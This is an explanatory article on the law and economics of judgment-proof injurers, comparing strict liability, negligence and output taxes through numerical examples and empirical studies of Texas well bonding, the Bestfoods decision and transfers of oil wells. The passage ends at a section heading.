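# Judgment-proof injurers and the choice between liability and output taxes

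## What does it mean that an injurer cannot pay, and how do liability and output taxes work?

A judgment-proof injurer is a person or firm that cannot pay in full the damages a court might order. If a court orders a company worth one million dollars to pay ten million, the victims will receive at most one million. This also weakens deterrence. Liability discourages harm by making injurers pay for it afterwards, and a company that knows in advance that it can lose at most one million has less to fear from a lawsuit. One possible remedy is an output tax, which is a charge on each unit a firm produces or sells, due whether or not an accident follows.

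Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled how limited assets weaken liability. The idea of taxing harmful activities is older, and economists usually trace it to A. C. Pigou. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2010) points out that governments have made limited use of such taxes, while liability covers harms ranging from oil spills to car collisions.

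### Why harm to others calls for correction

A firm deciding how to run a dangerous process considers its own costs, which include harm to outsiders only if a rule makes the firm pay for it. Without such a rule, the firm has no financial reason to buy precautions that protect only other people or to run the process less often to reduce that harm.

Sometimes the people affected can solve this by bargaining. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the example of a factory whose pollution does $1,000 of harm that a $100 smoke scrubber would prevent. The neighbour who suffers the harm would be willing to pay for the scrubber. Accident victims can rarely bargain this way, because nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

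The usual goal of a correction in this literature is to minimize the sum of what injurers spend on care and the expected harm that remains. Care means costly precautions that make an accident less likely or less severe. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates this calculation with a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000. Someone who faced that risk repeatedly would pay an average of $10,000 each time, and a risk-neutral party, which considers only averages, treats the risk as equivalent to a certain bill of $10,000.

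The level of care that minimizes total cost usually still allows some accidents that more care would prevent. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident causes a loss of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected accident loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best. Going from moderate to high care would cost another 3 but reduce the expected loss by only 2.

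### The running example

Suppose a firm makes one unit of output a year, such as one large batch of a chemical. An accident would cause 1,000 of harm to people living nearby, and the chance of an accident is 10%. The firm can buy a precaution for 20 that cuts the chance to 5%.

If the firm skips the precaution, expected harm is 10% of 1,000, or 100, and that is the whole social cost of the risk. If it buys the precaution, expected harm falls to 50, and adding the 20 spent gives a social cost of 70. The precaution lowers social cost by 30, so the firm ought to buy it.

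The example is deliberately simplified. The firm is risk-neutral and, for now, has unlimited assets. Its victims are strangers who can do nothing to protect themselves. Customers who knew a product was dangerous would pay less for it, which would give the firm some reason to be careful even without liability. The example also treats lawsuits as free, but Shavell cites estimates that the liability system's administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

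The table gives the firm's expected cost under each of the rules that the following paragraphs explain.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | 20 |
| Chance of an accident | 10% | 5% |
| Expected harm | 100 | 50 |
| Social cost | 100 | 70 |
| Firm's cost with no liability or tax | 0 | 20 |
| Firm's cost under strict liability | 100 | 70 |
| Firm's cost under the negligence rule | 100 | 20 |
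| Firm's cost under a tax equal to expected harm | 100 | 70 |

### Liability when the injurer can pay

Under strict liability the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The firm in the example then faces the same costs as society, 100 without the precaution and 70 with it, so it buys the precaution. The court only has to measure the harm after an accident, and doesn't need to know any chemical engineering.

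Under the negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the precaution, a firm that skips it expects to pay 100 in damages, while a firm that buys it spends 20 and owes nothing, so the firm again buys it. The court has a harder job than under strict liability because it must decide which precautions were worth their cost and then find out whether the firm took them. Negligence is still the dominant rule in practice, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

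Strict liability and negligence both lead injurers to take the right amount of care, but they differ in their effect on the activity level, which is how much of the risky activity takes place. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) develops this distinction using the example of drivers and pedestrians. Even careful drivers sometimes hit people, so more driving leads to more accidents. Under the negligence rule, a careful driver never pays for these accidents and so has no reason to count them when deciding whether a trip is worth making.

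In the chemical example, the activity level depends on which firms make a batch. Suppose one firm would earn 90 from its batch after ordinary production costs, and another would earn 40. The social cost of a batch made with the precaution is 70, so only the first firm's batch is worth making. Under strict liability, each firm compares its earnings with 70, and only the first firm produces. Under the negligence rule, each firm compares its earnings with 20, the price of the precaution, so the second firm also produces. It makes a profit of 20, while society loses 30.

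With many buyers and competing sellers, the same effect works through prices. In Shavell's example, a product costs 10 to make and 2 more for care, and even with that care it causes an expected harm of 3 to strangers. Competition pushes the price down to the seller's costs, which are 15 under strict liability and 12 under negligence. A customer who values the product at 13 buys it under negligence, although each unit costs society 15.

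The general statement is short. Write x for spending on care per unit, p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of care, h for the harm, z for the number of units and b(z) for the benefit from producing them. Society wants to maximise

b(z) − z[x + p(x)h].

The term in square brackets is the social cost per unit, which is 70 in the example when x is 20. The best level of care minimises this cost, and at the best activity level the benefit of one more unit equals it. A solvent injurer under strict liability pays x for care and h after each accident, so it maximises the same expression and chooses the same care and output. Under the negligence rule, a careful injurer maximises b(z) − zx, which leaves out the harm, so its output is too high.

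The analysis so far assumes that damages equal the harm. Noncompensatory damages are damages that a court deliberately sets above or below the harm, such as the punitive damages it awards on top of compensation. Under strict liability, if an injurer is solvent and victims always sue, damages above the harm lead it to take too much care and produce too little. If the court in the example doubled the award to 2,000, the careful firm would expect to pay 100 in damages and 20 for the precaution. It would then not make a batch that earns 90, even though the batch's social cost is only 70. Damages below the harm have the opposite effects.

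In this setting, a court can depart from exact compensation in one way without harming incentives. Instead of measuring the harm in each case, it can award the mean harm for that type of accident, which is called average compensation. If half of the chemical accidents cost 500 and half cost 1,500, awarding 1,000 every time leaves the firm's expected costs at 100 and 70, as before. This equivalence depends on the firm being able to pay whatever the court orders.

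### The tax when the injurer can pay

Instead of a court, a tax office could charge the firm for the expected harm from each batch, which is 100 without the precaution and 50 with it. The firm then pays 100 if it skips the precaution and 70 if it takes it, made up of 50 in tax and 20 for the precaution. These totals are the same as under strict liability, so the firm again buys the precaution and makes the batch only if the batch earns more than 70.

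If a firm can pay for all the harm it might cause, a tax of this kind and strict liability affect the firm in the same way. But victims receive damages under liability and nothing directly from a tax. The tax office also needs more information than the court does. It must estimate the chance of an accident in advance, and it must be able to tell careful firms from careless ones to charge them different rates. Shavell thinks actual harm is often easier to measure than expected harm, though not always, since some harm is hard to trace to its source.

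### Where limits on payment come from

The payment limit is the most that an injurer can be made to pay. The simplest source of a limit is a shortage of assets. A person of modest means can start a devastating fire, and a small firm's product can kill many people. Large firms can also cause more harm than they can pay for. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Liability insurance raises the limit by the amount of coverage, but some harm is uninsurable, meaning that neither the injurer nor any insurer could pay for it.

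Corporate law also limits what victims can collect. Shareholders in a limited company normally risk only what they invested, so victims can claim what the company owns but usually not its owners' other assets. A company can also reduce the assets available to victims. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, describe corporations that sell their assets, pay out the proceeds and dissolve. Most American states respond with a "trust fund" doctrine that keeps former shareholders liable for the corporation's debts, but only briefly.

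Other limits come from statute and can protect even defendants with plenty of money. When Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan wrote in 2005, the US Oil Pollution Act capped the liability of an onshore facility at $350 million, and Florida capped claims against certain government agencies at $100,000 per incident. In 1982 a Florida court applied that cap to 65 homeowners together because their losses came from a single occurrence. Deterrence depends on how much a defendant can be made to pay, so in this respect a rich defendant with a cap of $100,000 resembles a poor one with $100,000 in the bank.

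### Inability to pay and escape from suit

Liability can also fail because nobody sues. Victims may not know who harmed them or may be unable to prove it, the claim may be too small to justify a lawyer, or the time limit for suing may have run out. This problem, called escape from suit, differs from inability to pay, but either one leaves the injurer paying less than the harm it causes.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan complain that earlier writers used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms. Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, did list the two problems as separate reasons why liability may work badly, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan are clearer about the form each takes. The chance of escaping suit reduces the injurer's expected payment proportionally, while inability to pay puts a ceiling on what the injurer can pay.

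Compare two firms, each of which might cause a small accident costing 200 or a large one costing 1,000. Victims of the first firm manage to sue only half the time, so on average it pays 100 for a small accident and 500 for a large one. The second firm is always sued but has only 500 in assets, so it pays the full 200 for a small accident and 500 for a large one. Both firms pay the same on average for a large accident, but the first has only half the second's incentive to avoid small ones, for which the second bears the full cost.

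Escaping suit and being unable to pay also call for different remedies. If victims succeed in suing with probability q, a court can restore the injurer's expected payment by multiplying damages by 1/q. An injurer that escapes half the time should pay double when it is caught, which is a reason for punitive damages against, say, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. Multiplying damages has no effect on a firm that already can't pay the original award. A firm with assets of 500 pays 500 whether the court orders 1,000 or 2,000. Shavell notes that limited assets can also defeat the multiplier when the original problem was escape. A firm with assets of 1,000 could pay for the accident itself, but not the doubled award needed to make up for the times it escaped.

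### Why the timing of payment matters

If the chemical firm has 300, it cannot pay for an accident that costs 1,000. It can pay a tax of 100, and it can more easily pay a total of 70 for the precaution, which costs 20, and the lower tax of 50. The tax office collects before anyone knows whether an accident will happen, so it charges every firm the expected harm. After an accident, a court has to seek the whole 1,000 from the firm that had it.

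Shavell gives a starker example, in which a firm with $100,000 releases pollution that has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay only a tenth of the harm after an accident, but beforehand it could pay the full expected harm of $10,000 and have $90,000 left.

The tax's advantage over liability has limits. In the chemical example, a firm with only 40 could not pay even the lower tax. When harm is nearly certain, expected harm is almost as large as the harm itself, so a tax equal to expected harm is hardly easier to pay than damages. The gap between expected and actual harm is widest for rare, very large accidents. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing a million both have an expected harm of 100. A firm with 300 could pay the tax in either case, but it could cover only 0.03% of the harm from the larger accident.

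## How does a limit on payment change what injurers do?

In his 1986 model, Shavell found that a payment limit leads injurers to take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often. The chemical firm in the running example does both when it has only 300 to pay for an accident that would cause 1,000 of harm.

### Too little care

Suppose a precaution costs 20 and cuts the chance of an accident that causes 1,000 in harm from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay in full takes the precaution because it reduces the firm's expected payment by 50. A firm with only 300 skips it because the reduction is just 5% of 300, or 15.

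The firm buys the precaution if 5% of its assets is at least 20, so it needs assets of at least 400. A firm with assets of 400 bears only 40% of the harm of 1,000, but the precaution is cheap enough that the firm still buys it. If the precaution cost 45, it would still be worth buying from society's point of view, but only firms with assets of at least 900 would buy it. As firms' assets fall, they therefore give up expensive precautions before cheap ones.

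In Shavell's model the injurer can choose any level of care, so care changes smoothly. A solvent injurer under strict liability chooses x to minimise x + p(x)h. It stops where one more unit of spending would reduce expected harm by exactly one unit, or

−p′(x)h = 1,

where p′(x) is the change in the probability of an accident from a little more care. A risk-neutral injurer with assets y, smaller than h, minimises x + p(x)y and stops where −p′(x)y = 1. Each extra unit of care does less good than the one before it, so the injurer with less at stake stops sooner. An injurer with very low assets takes no care at all, and above that point care rises with assets.

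### Too much activity

The payment limit also affects the decision whether to produce. A batch is worth making if its benefit exceeds x + p(x)h, but the injurer makes it whenever the benefit exceeds x + p(x)y. With assets of 300 and no precaution, the chemical firm expects to pay 30 in damages per batch. It therefore makes a batch that earns 40, for an expected profit of 10, even though the batch causes 100 of expected harm and a net social loss of 60. A batch that earns 90 was worth making with the precaution, but without it the expected harm exceeds the benefit by 10.

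A firm may have enough assets to take proper care and still produce too much. A firm with assets of 600 buys the precaution and expects to pay 30 in damages, for a total cost of 50. It would therefore make a batch that earns 60, even though the social cost is 70 and society loses 10 on net. The firm's own cost reaches 70 only when its assets reach 1,000.

### Why the negligence rule preserves care better

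Under the negligence rule a careful firm owes nothing, so taking the precaution saves the firm its whole expected liability. With assets of 300, a firm expects to lose 30 if it is careless, so it spends 20 on the precaution. A firm will take the precaution under this rule once 10% of its assets reaches the precaution's cost of 20, which means it needs assets of 200. Under strict liability it needs 400.

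Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, explain the difference between negligence and strict liability in terms of subsidies. Limited assets in effect subsidise careless injurers, who leave part of the harm unpaid. The negligence rule subsidises careful injurers, who pay for none of the harm that remains. This second subsidy counteracts the first, so negligence still induces care at asset levels where strict liability would fail to do so.

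| Firm's assets | Strict liability: precaution? | Firm's cost per batch | Negligence: precaution? | Firm's cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | No | 15 | No | 15 |
| 300 | No | 30 | Yes | 20 |
| 600 | Yes | 50 | Yes | 20 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 70 | Yes | 20 |

Under negligence, the firm's cost never exceeds 20, however rich the firm is. It therefore still makes too many batches, for the same reason a solvent firm does.

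In the example, which rule does better depends on the firm's assets. Below 200, neither rule makes the firm take the precaution. Between 200 and 400, only negligence does. At 300, negligence allows batches that earn between 20 and 30, which strict liability would have stopped, but it saves society 30 on every other batch the firm makes. From 400 upwards, the firm takes the precaution under both rules, and strict liability prevents more of the batches that are not worth making.

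A court may get more care from a firm that poor by requiring less. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs 12 and lowers the chance of an accident to 7%. A firm with 150 ignores a legal duty to spend 20, because its expected loss from being negligent is only 15. If the law required just the cheaper precaution, the firm would spend 12 to avoid that loss, and social cost would fall from 100 to 82. *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) proves more generally that the best legal standard is the lower of the ideal level of care and the highest level the injurer would choose to meet. In one of the paper's examples, the injurer meets the ideal standard as long as its assets are at least 37% of the harm. Below that, a softer standard produces more care than a strict one. The drawback is that the court must know how much the injurer owns, and leniency towards poor injurers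 would also give firms a reason to stay poor.

### Why injurers do not simply insure

A firm that cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it. With assets of 300 and no precaution, the chemical firm's expected loss is 30. An insurer that would have to pay 1,000 after an accident must charge at least 100 to break even. Of that premium, 70 would cover harm that the firm would otherwise leave unpaid. If the insurer could verify the precaution and cut the premium to 50, the firm would still spend 70 on the premium and the precaution together to avoid an expected loss of 30.

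Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause buys no insurance. A risk-averse injurer, which would pay extra for certainty, buys none if its assets are below a critical level. Above that level it buys full cover and takes the right amount of care, provided that insurers can observe its care and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, the critical level is higher and an injurer above it buys only partial cover, because a fully insured injurer would have no reason to be careful and insurers would price the policy on that assumption. Some laws make insurance compulsory.

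### Precautions that make accidents smaller

In the running example the precaution makes an accident less likely but leaves its size alone. Many precautions work differently, and Dari Mattiacci and de Geest sort them into four kinds:

- **Probability only.** A pilot who takes more care crashes less often, but a crash does the same harm.
- **Magnitude only.** A neighbour who makes less noise at night does less harm, though the harm is going to happen anyway.
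- **Both at once.** A motorist who slows down has fewer accidents and milder ones.
- **Each separately.** A shipowner can buy navigation equipment to avoid a wreck and lifeboats to save people if one happens.

When care reduces the size of the harm but not the probability of an accident, an injurer takes either the ideal level of care or none. Let p be the fixed probability of an accident, and let h(x) be the harm when the injurer spends x on care. If the injurer can pay for that harm, its expected cost is ph(x) + x. This equals the social cost, so its best choice while solvent is the ideal care x*. If the harm exceeds the injurer's assets t, an accident takes everything it has, and its expected cost is pt + x. A little more care then raises x without changing pt, so an injurer that expects to be insolvent minimizes its cost by taking no care.

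The injurer compares these two options. It takes the ideal care if

ph(x*) + x* ≤ pt,

and dividing by p gives

t ≥ h(x*) + x*/p.

Below that level of assets it takes no care.

Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would do 5,000 of harm, and a firm can spend 50 on a containment system that cuts the harm to 200. The system reduces expected social cost from 500 to 70. By the formula, a firm needs assets of at least 200 + 50/0.1, or 700, for the system to be worth buying. A firm with assets of 600 expects to lose 70 with the system (50 for the system and 20 in expected damages) but only 60 without it. It therefore doesn't buy the system, even though it could pay in full for the 200 of harm that would remain.

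This firm would not take partial measures either. If spending 25 would cut the harm to 2,500, the firm would still lose all 600 of its assets in an accident, so it would gain nothing from the spending. Having more assets would not change its choice until they reached 700, when it would switch to full care. By contrast, when precautions reduce the probability of an accident, a somewhat richer injurer usually takes somewhat more care.

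Rare accidents are especially troublesome because x*/p is large when p is small. If the accident had a 2% chance, the containment system would still be worth buying, since it would prevent 96 of expected harm for 50. But the threshold would rise to 200 + 50/0.02, so a firm would buy the system only if it had at least 2,700, even though it would then owe at most 200 after an accident.

A negligence rule also helps here. If the law requires the system, a firm that installs it spends 50 and owes nothing, so it complies when pt is at least x*, that is, when its assets are at least x*/p. In the original example, that threshold is 500. The firm with assets of 600 now installs the system, because 50 is less than the 60 it would expect to pay in damages without it.

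When one precaution affects both the probability of an accident and the size of the harm, an injurer may take some care even though it expects an accident to make it insolvent. Suppose a delivery company has assets of 600 and faces a 10% chance of an accident that does 5,000 of harm. Driving much more slowly would cost it 30 and reduce the chance to 8% and the harm to 500. Driving slightly more slowly would cost 5 and reduce the chance to 9% and the harm to 4,000. The much slower speed is best for society, but its expected cost to the company is 70, compared with 59 for driving slightly more slowly and 60 for no change. The company therefore slows down slightly, to reduce the chance of losing its 600. The reduction in harm from 5,000 to 4,000 doesn't affect its choice, because an accident would cost it 600 in either case.

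### When limited assets lead to too much care

A limit on payment can also push spending on a precaution above the ideal level, for example when the injurer substitutes one precaution for another. Suppose the firm with the containment system can also buy an alarm for 20 that halves the chance of an accident to 5%. The table compares the firm's options if it has 600.

| What the firm buys | Social cost | Firm's cost under strict liability |
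|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 60 |
| Alarm only | 270 | 50 |
| Containment only | 70 | 70 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

Society does best with containment alone. Once containment has cut the harm to 200, the alarm would prevent only 10 of expected harm for its price of 20. The firm instead buys only the alarm. Without containment, every accident costs it 600, so it has more reason to prevent accidents than a firm whose accidents cost 200. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find this pattern at intermediate levels of assets. Poorer injurers neglect both kinds of precaution, and richer ones choose the ideal combination. In the example, the option to buy an alarm also raises the assets the firm needs to make the ideal choice from 700 to 1,000, because the alarm makes going without containment cheaper for the firm.

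The economist T. Randolph Beard found another route to excessive care in 1990. Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort, which leaves the injurer's wealth untouched. But many precautions cost money, and money that a firm has spent on safety is no longer there for victims to claim. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of Beard's argument. An injurer with assets A that spends x on care has A − x left to lose, so it minimises

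x + p(x)(A − x).

If an accident happens, an injurer whose assets fall short of the damages would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. A unit of care therefore has an expected cost of only 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident. This discount encourages care, while the shortfall in assets discourages it, and either effect can be larger.

In the running example, the discount is small. The precaution costs 20, but in the 5% of cases where an accident still happens, the firm would have lost that 20 to its victims anyway. The effective price is therefore 19, and the firm buys the precaution once its assets reach 380 instead of 400.

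The discount matters more when accidents are likely. Suppose an accident that does 1,000 of harm has a 50% chance of happening, and a precaution costing 120 would lower the chance to 40%. The precaution isn't worth buying, since it prevents only 100 of expected harm. A firm with ample assets would not buy it, because its expected cost is 500 without the precaution and 520 with it. A firm with assets of 900 expects to lose 450 if it does nothing. If it buys the precaution, it has only 780 left to pay damages, so its expected cost is 120 plus 40% of 780, or 432, and it is better off buying. Only firms with assets between 720 and 1,070 would buy the precaution.

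Miceli and Segerson find that this pattern holds generally. Under strict liability, injurers with few assets take too little care. Care increases with assets and may rise above the ideal level before falling back once the injurer can pay in full. Under negligence, care does not exceed the ideal level, because an injurer that already meets the legal standard gains nothing from further care.

Legal costs can also give a poor injurer a reason to spend money on safety. Suppose a lawsuit would cost each side 30, and the injurer pays its own lawyers before its victims. If a firm with 65 spends nothing on care, victims of an accident can recover 35, so they sue and the firm loses all 65. If it spends 5 on care, victims could recover only 30, which would just cover their own legal costs, so they do not sue. If the chance of an accident is 10%, the firm has spent 5 to avoid an expected loss of 6.5.

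Beard's effect arises only when the injurer pays for care and damages out of the same assets. It does not arise under a statutory cap on damages, because the cap stays the same however much the injurer spends on safety. The effect also shrinks as accidents become rarer. If the chance of an accident is one in ten thousand, the discount on care is a hundredth of one percent, and for practical purposes only the shortfall in assets matters.

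### How firms choose their own limit

The models so far take the injurer's assets as given, but a firm can reduce the assets it puts at risk. Suppose the chemical firm has plenty of money and moves its process into a subsidiary that holds only 100. Before the move, the firm's expected cost per batch was 70. The subsidiary skips the precaution and expects to lose 10 per batch, so the company as a whole saves 60 while the social cost rises from 70 to 100.

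*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how New York taxi owners shielded their assets from accident victims in the 1990s. The most valuable asset of a taxi business was its medallion, the licence to operate a cab, worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed against their medallions, and the lenders' claims came ahead of those of accident victims. Owners of large fleets also divided them into companies with two or three medallions each, so that victims of an accident with one cab could not claim against the rest of the fleet. The paper also mentions that the French oil company Elf Aquitaine, after a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, chose to give up ownership of its oil before it was shipped to American refineries.

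They use a small example to show how debt affects care. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn another $200 in cash. There is a 20% chance of an accident that would do $1,000 of harm. He can reduce that chance to 10% through effort that he minds as much as losing $18.

If the loan is secured, so that the lender is repaid before any victim, the lender takes no risk and charges no interest. The entrepreneur would lose the remaining $200 in an accident. Reducing the chance of an accident by ten percentage points is worth $20 to him, so he makes the effort.

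Suppose instead that, to protect victims, the law requires that they be paid before the lender. The lender would then get nothing after an accident, so to break even it demands about $333 when there is no accident. That leaves the entrepreneur with $167 to lose if an accident happens. The effort is now worth $16.70 to him, less than the $18 it costs, so he doesn't make it and accidents become more likely.

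Secured debt seems harmless up to $300, but the entrepreneur can borrow $500 against the medallion and the future cash together and spend the extra $200 at once. He then has nothing left to lose, so he makes no effort. He ends up with $200 instead of an expected $162 after the cost of effort, while victims' expected uncompensated harm rises from $80 to $200. In Che and Spier's general model, an unregulated firm likewise borrows against everything it will earn and takes no precautions, even if it could have paid for all the harm.

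Making the lender pay what the entrepreneur cannot would stop the excessive borrowing, but the lender would charge still more to cover its own risk. In the example, it would demand about $389, so the entrepreneur would have only $111 to lose and even less reason to make an effort. Che and Spier prefer giving lenders priority over victims only up to the amount the business needs, which is $300 in the example. The entrepreneur then gains nothing by borrowing more and still has $200 to lose. This rule depends on a court or legislature knowing how much the business needs, which is easier to determine for a taxi business than for most firms.

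### What firms have done in practice

If liability drives firms to limit what they can lose, stricter liability should produce more small firms in dangerous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this effect in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. Such hazards give a company a strong reason to hand the dangerous work to a separate firm, and the delay leaves that firm plenty of time to disappear. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to faster entry of small corporations into risky sectors. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to this outsourcing.

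Later work only partly supports this finding. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states that introduced strict liability for toxic pollution at different times. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks, who found that the oil industry as a whole brought more of its operations in-house as liability increased, the opposite of what Ringleb and Wiggins's work would suggest. They also cite work by Ulph and Valentini in which firms borrowed more from banks when environmental liability rose, although the effect was weaker where the banks were liable too. Firms therefore seem to reorganise in response to liability, but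 a general shift to small companies looks doubtful.

#### Texas oil producers

Texas provides better evidence on how small firms behave. An oil or gas producer must eventually seal, or "plug", its wells to stop them leaking. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. Around the year 2000, two-fifths of Texas producers had annual revenue below about $86,000 in 2010 dollars, so plugging a single expensive well could cost them more than two years' revenue.

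In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every producer to post a bond, a guarantee from a third party to cover costs that the producer failed to pay. Premiums depended on a producer's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law's staggered start to measure its effects. Producers had to renew their licences every year in a month assigned by the state regulator, and the requirement applied to each producer from its first renewal in or after March 2002. Boomhower could therefore compare bonded and unbonded firms in the same month, and firms could not choose their group.

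The bonding requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points. Small firms accounted for nearly all of the increase. Among producers active since before 1997, 28% of the smallest fifth left in the year of the change, up from 17% the year before. The share stayed at 7% for the largest fifth. The smallest four-fifths of firms also cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Boomhower ran the same test on the three years before and after the change and found no measurable effect of licence renewal.

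Environmental outcomes also improved. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month in total to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), violations barely changed among large drillers but declined noticeably among small ones. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

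The blowout figure is less certain than the others because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms and instead compared statewide totals before and after the law. When he used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to 51%, which is still large. He also reviewed every other rule that the Texas regulator changed in 2001 and 2002 and found that most were procedural.

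The pattern fits Shavell's model closely. Firms with few assets had been operating when they should not have and taking too little care, and both changed once someone had to guarantee their debts. Firms that could already pay hardly reacted. However, bond issuers also had a reason to turn away careless producers, and the results do not separate this effect from that of the higher payment limit.

#### Parent companies and toxic waste

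Texas made it harder to avoid paying, whereas a 1998 US Supreme Court decision made it easier for some companies but not others, which allows a test in the other direction. The case, *United States v. Bestfoods*, concerned the Superfund law of 1980, under which the federal government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before the decision, appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that could not. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to do so, while others held it liable only in cases such as fraud. The Supreme Court ruled out the broad tests, so parents gained protection in the parts of the country where courts had used them.

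Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in those areas with plants elsewhere from 1994 to 2003. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, so differences between companies or industries are unlikely to explain the results.

In the five years after the decision, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection. These plants also made 15% to 17% fewer process changes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably. The increase in pollution was concentrated among financially weaker subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters because a solvent subsidiary pays for its own clean-up. Investors seem to have understood that this protection was valuable,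 because shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

The *Bestfoods* decision reduced care but did not change the activity level, whereas the Texas law affected both. Akey and Appel suggest that the costs of cleaning up and preventing ground pollution are often fixed, so they do not affect how much it is most profitable for a plant to produce. The decision's effect on pollution was also much smaller than the changes in Texas. One likely reason is that it changed only who pays when a subsidiary has run out of money, while other federal rules on handling waste at working plants stayed in force.

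Large companies can reach their payment limit too. Akey and Appel list Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered a fraction of what it had claimed.

#### Selling the liability

A solvent company can also transfer a liability to a firm that will never pay it. Suppose a well will earn 30 more and then cost 100 to plug. To a solvent owner it is worth −70. To a buyer with no other assets it is worth close to 30, since the buyer can collect the revenue and then go out of business. The solvent owner could pay the buyer to take the well and both would gain, at the expense of whoever has to deal with the unplugged well.

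Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, examined hundreds of thousands of transfers of American oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. Wells changed hands more often as they aged and earned less, and the least valuable wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. Transferred wells produced about as much as similar wells that had not changed hands, but they were less likely to be plugged. Small firms may acquire old wells because they specialise in running them cheaply, but if they were simply better operators, one might expect them to get more out of the wells.

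## When is an output tax better than liability?

A firm can avoid the cost of plugging an old well by selling it to a firm that will never plug it, because the bill comes years later. It can't avoid an output tax this way, since it must pay the tax before it may produce. In *On the Limitation of Penalties and the Non-Equivalence of Penalties and Taxes*, Marette, Gozlan and Coestier (2004) compared penalties and taxes in a market where harm grows with output and firms can pay damages only from their profits. They found that a tax does as well as a penalty when harm is moderate and better when harm is large.

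### Two firms in one market

The following numbers illustrate Marette and colleagues' algebraic model. Two identical firms sell the same product at a price of 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output. Production costs nothing. Each firm has a 19% chance of an accident, which would do 300 of harm to outsiders for every unit that firm has made, so expected harm is 57 per unit. The firms cannot change the risk, and their only assets are their sales revenue.

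A unit is worth making if some buyer values it at 57 or more. This is true of the first 43 units, so the best output is 43. Welfare here means buyers' gains plus profits and government revenue, minus expected harm. At an output of 43, welfare is 43²/2, or about 925.

Without any intervention, the firms produce more than that. Each chooses its output taking the other's as given (Cournot competition). If the other firm makes q₂, a firm that makes q₁ earns (100 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, so its most profitable output is (100 − q₂)/2. Both firms are at their most profitable output, given the other's, when each makes 33.3. Total output is then 66.7, the price is 33.3 and welfare is 644. Buyers value each of the last 24 units at less than its expected harm.

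With a tax of t per unit, each firm makes (100 − t)/3. A tax of 35.5 reduces total output to 43 and raises the price to 57. The best tax is lower than the expected harm of 57 because the two firms already hold back some output to keep the price up.

### Why a large penalty does not reduce output

The regulator could instead charge a firm a penalty of f per unit of output, but only after an accident. The effect on the firm is the same whether the penalty is a fine or damages paid to victims. A firm's revenue and its penalty both grow in proportion to its output, so it can pay in full whenever the price is at least f.

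A firm that can pay a penalty of f per unit expects to lose 0.19f on each unit and responds as it would to a tax of that amount. Matching the tax of 35.5 would require a penalty of 187 per unit. But at the best output a firm takes in only 57 per unit, so it could not pay that penalty.

A firm that cannot pay the full penalty for an accident loses all its revenue if one occurs, however large the penalty. Its expected profit is 81% of its revenue at every output, so its most profitable output is the same as it would be without liability, even if the penalty rises from 300 to 3,000.

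Liability fails more completely in the model of Marette and colleagues than in Shavell's, where a firm with a fixed 300 to lose still counts an expected loss of 30 for each batch it makes. In the Marette model, the firm can lose only its profit from the activity, so the threat of liability acts like a 19% tax on profit.

### How two outcomes can coexist

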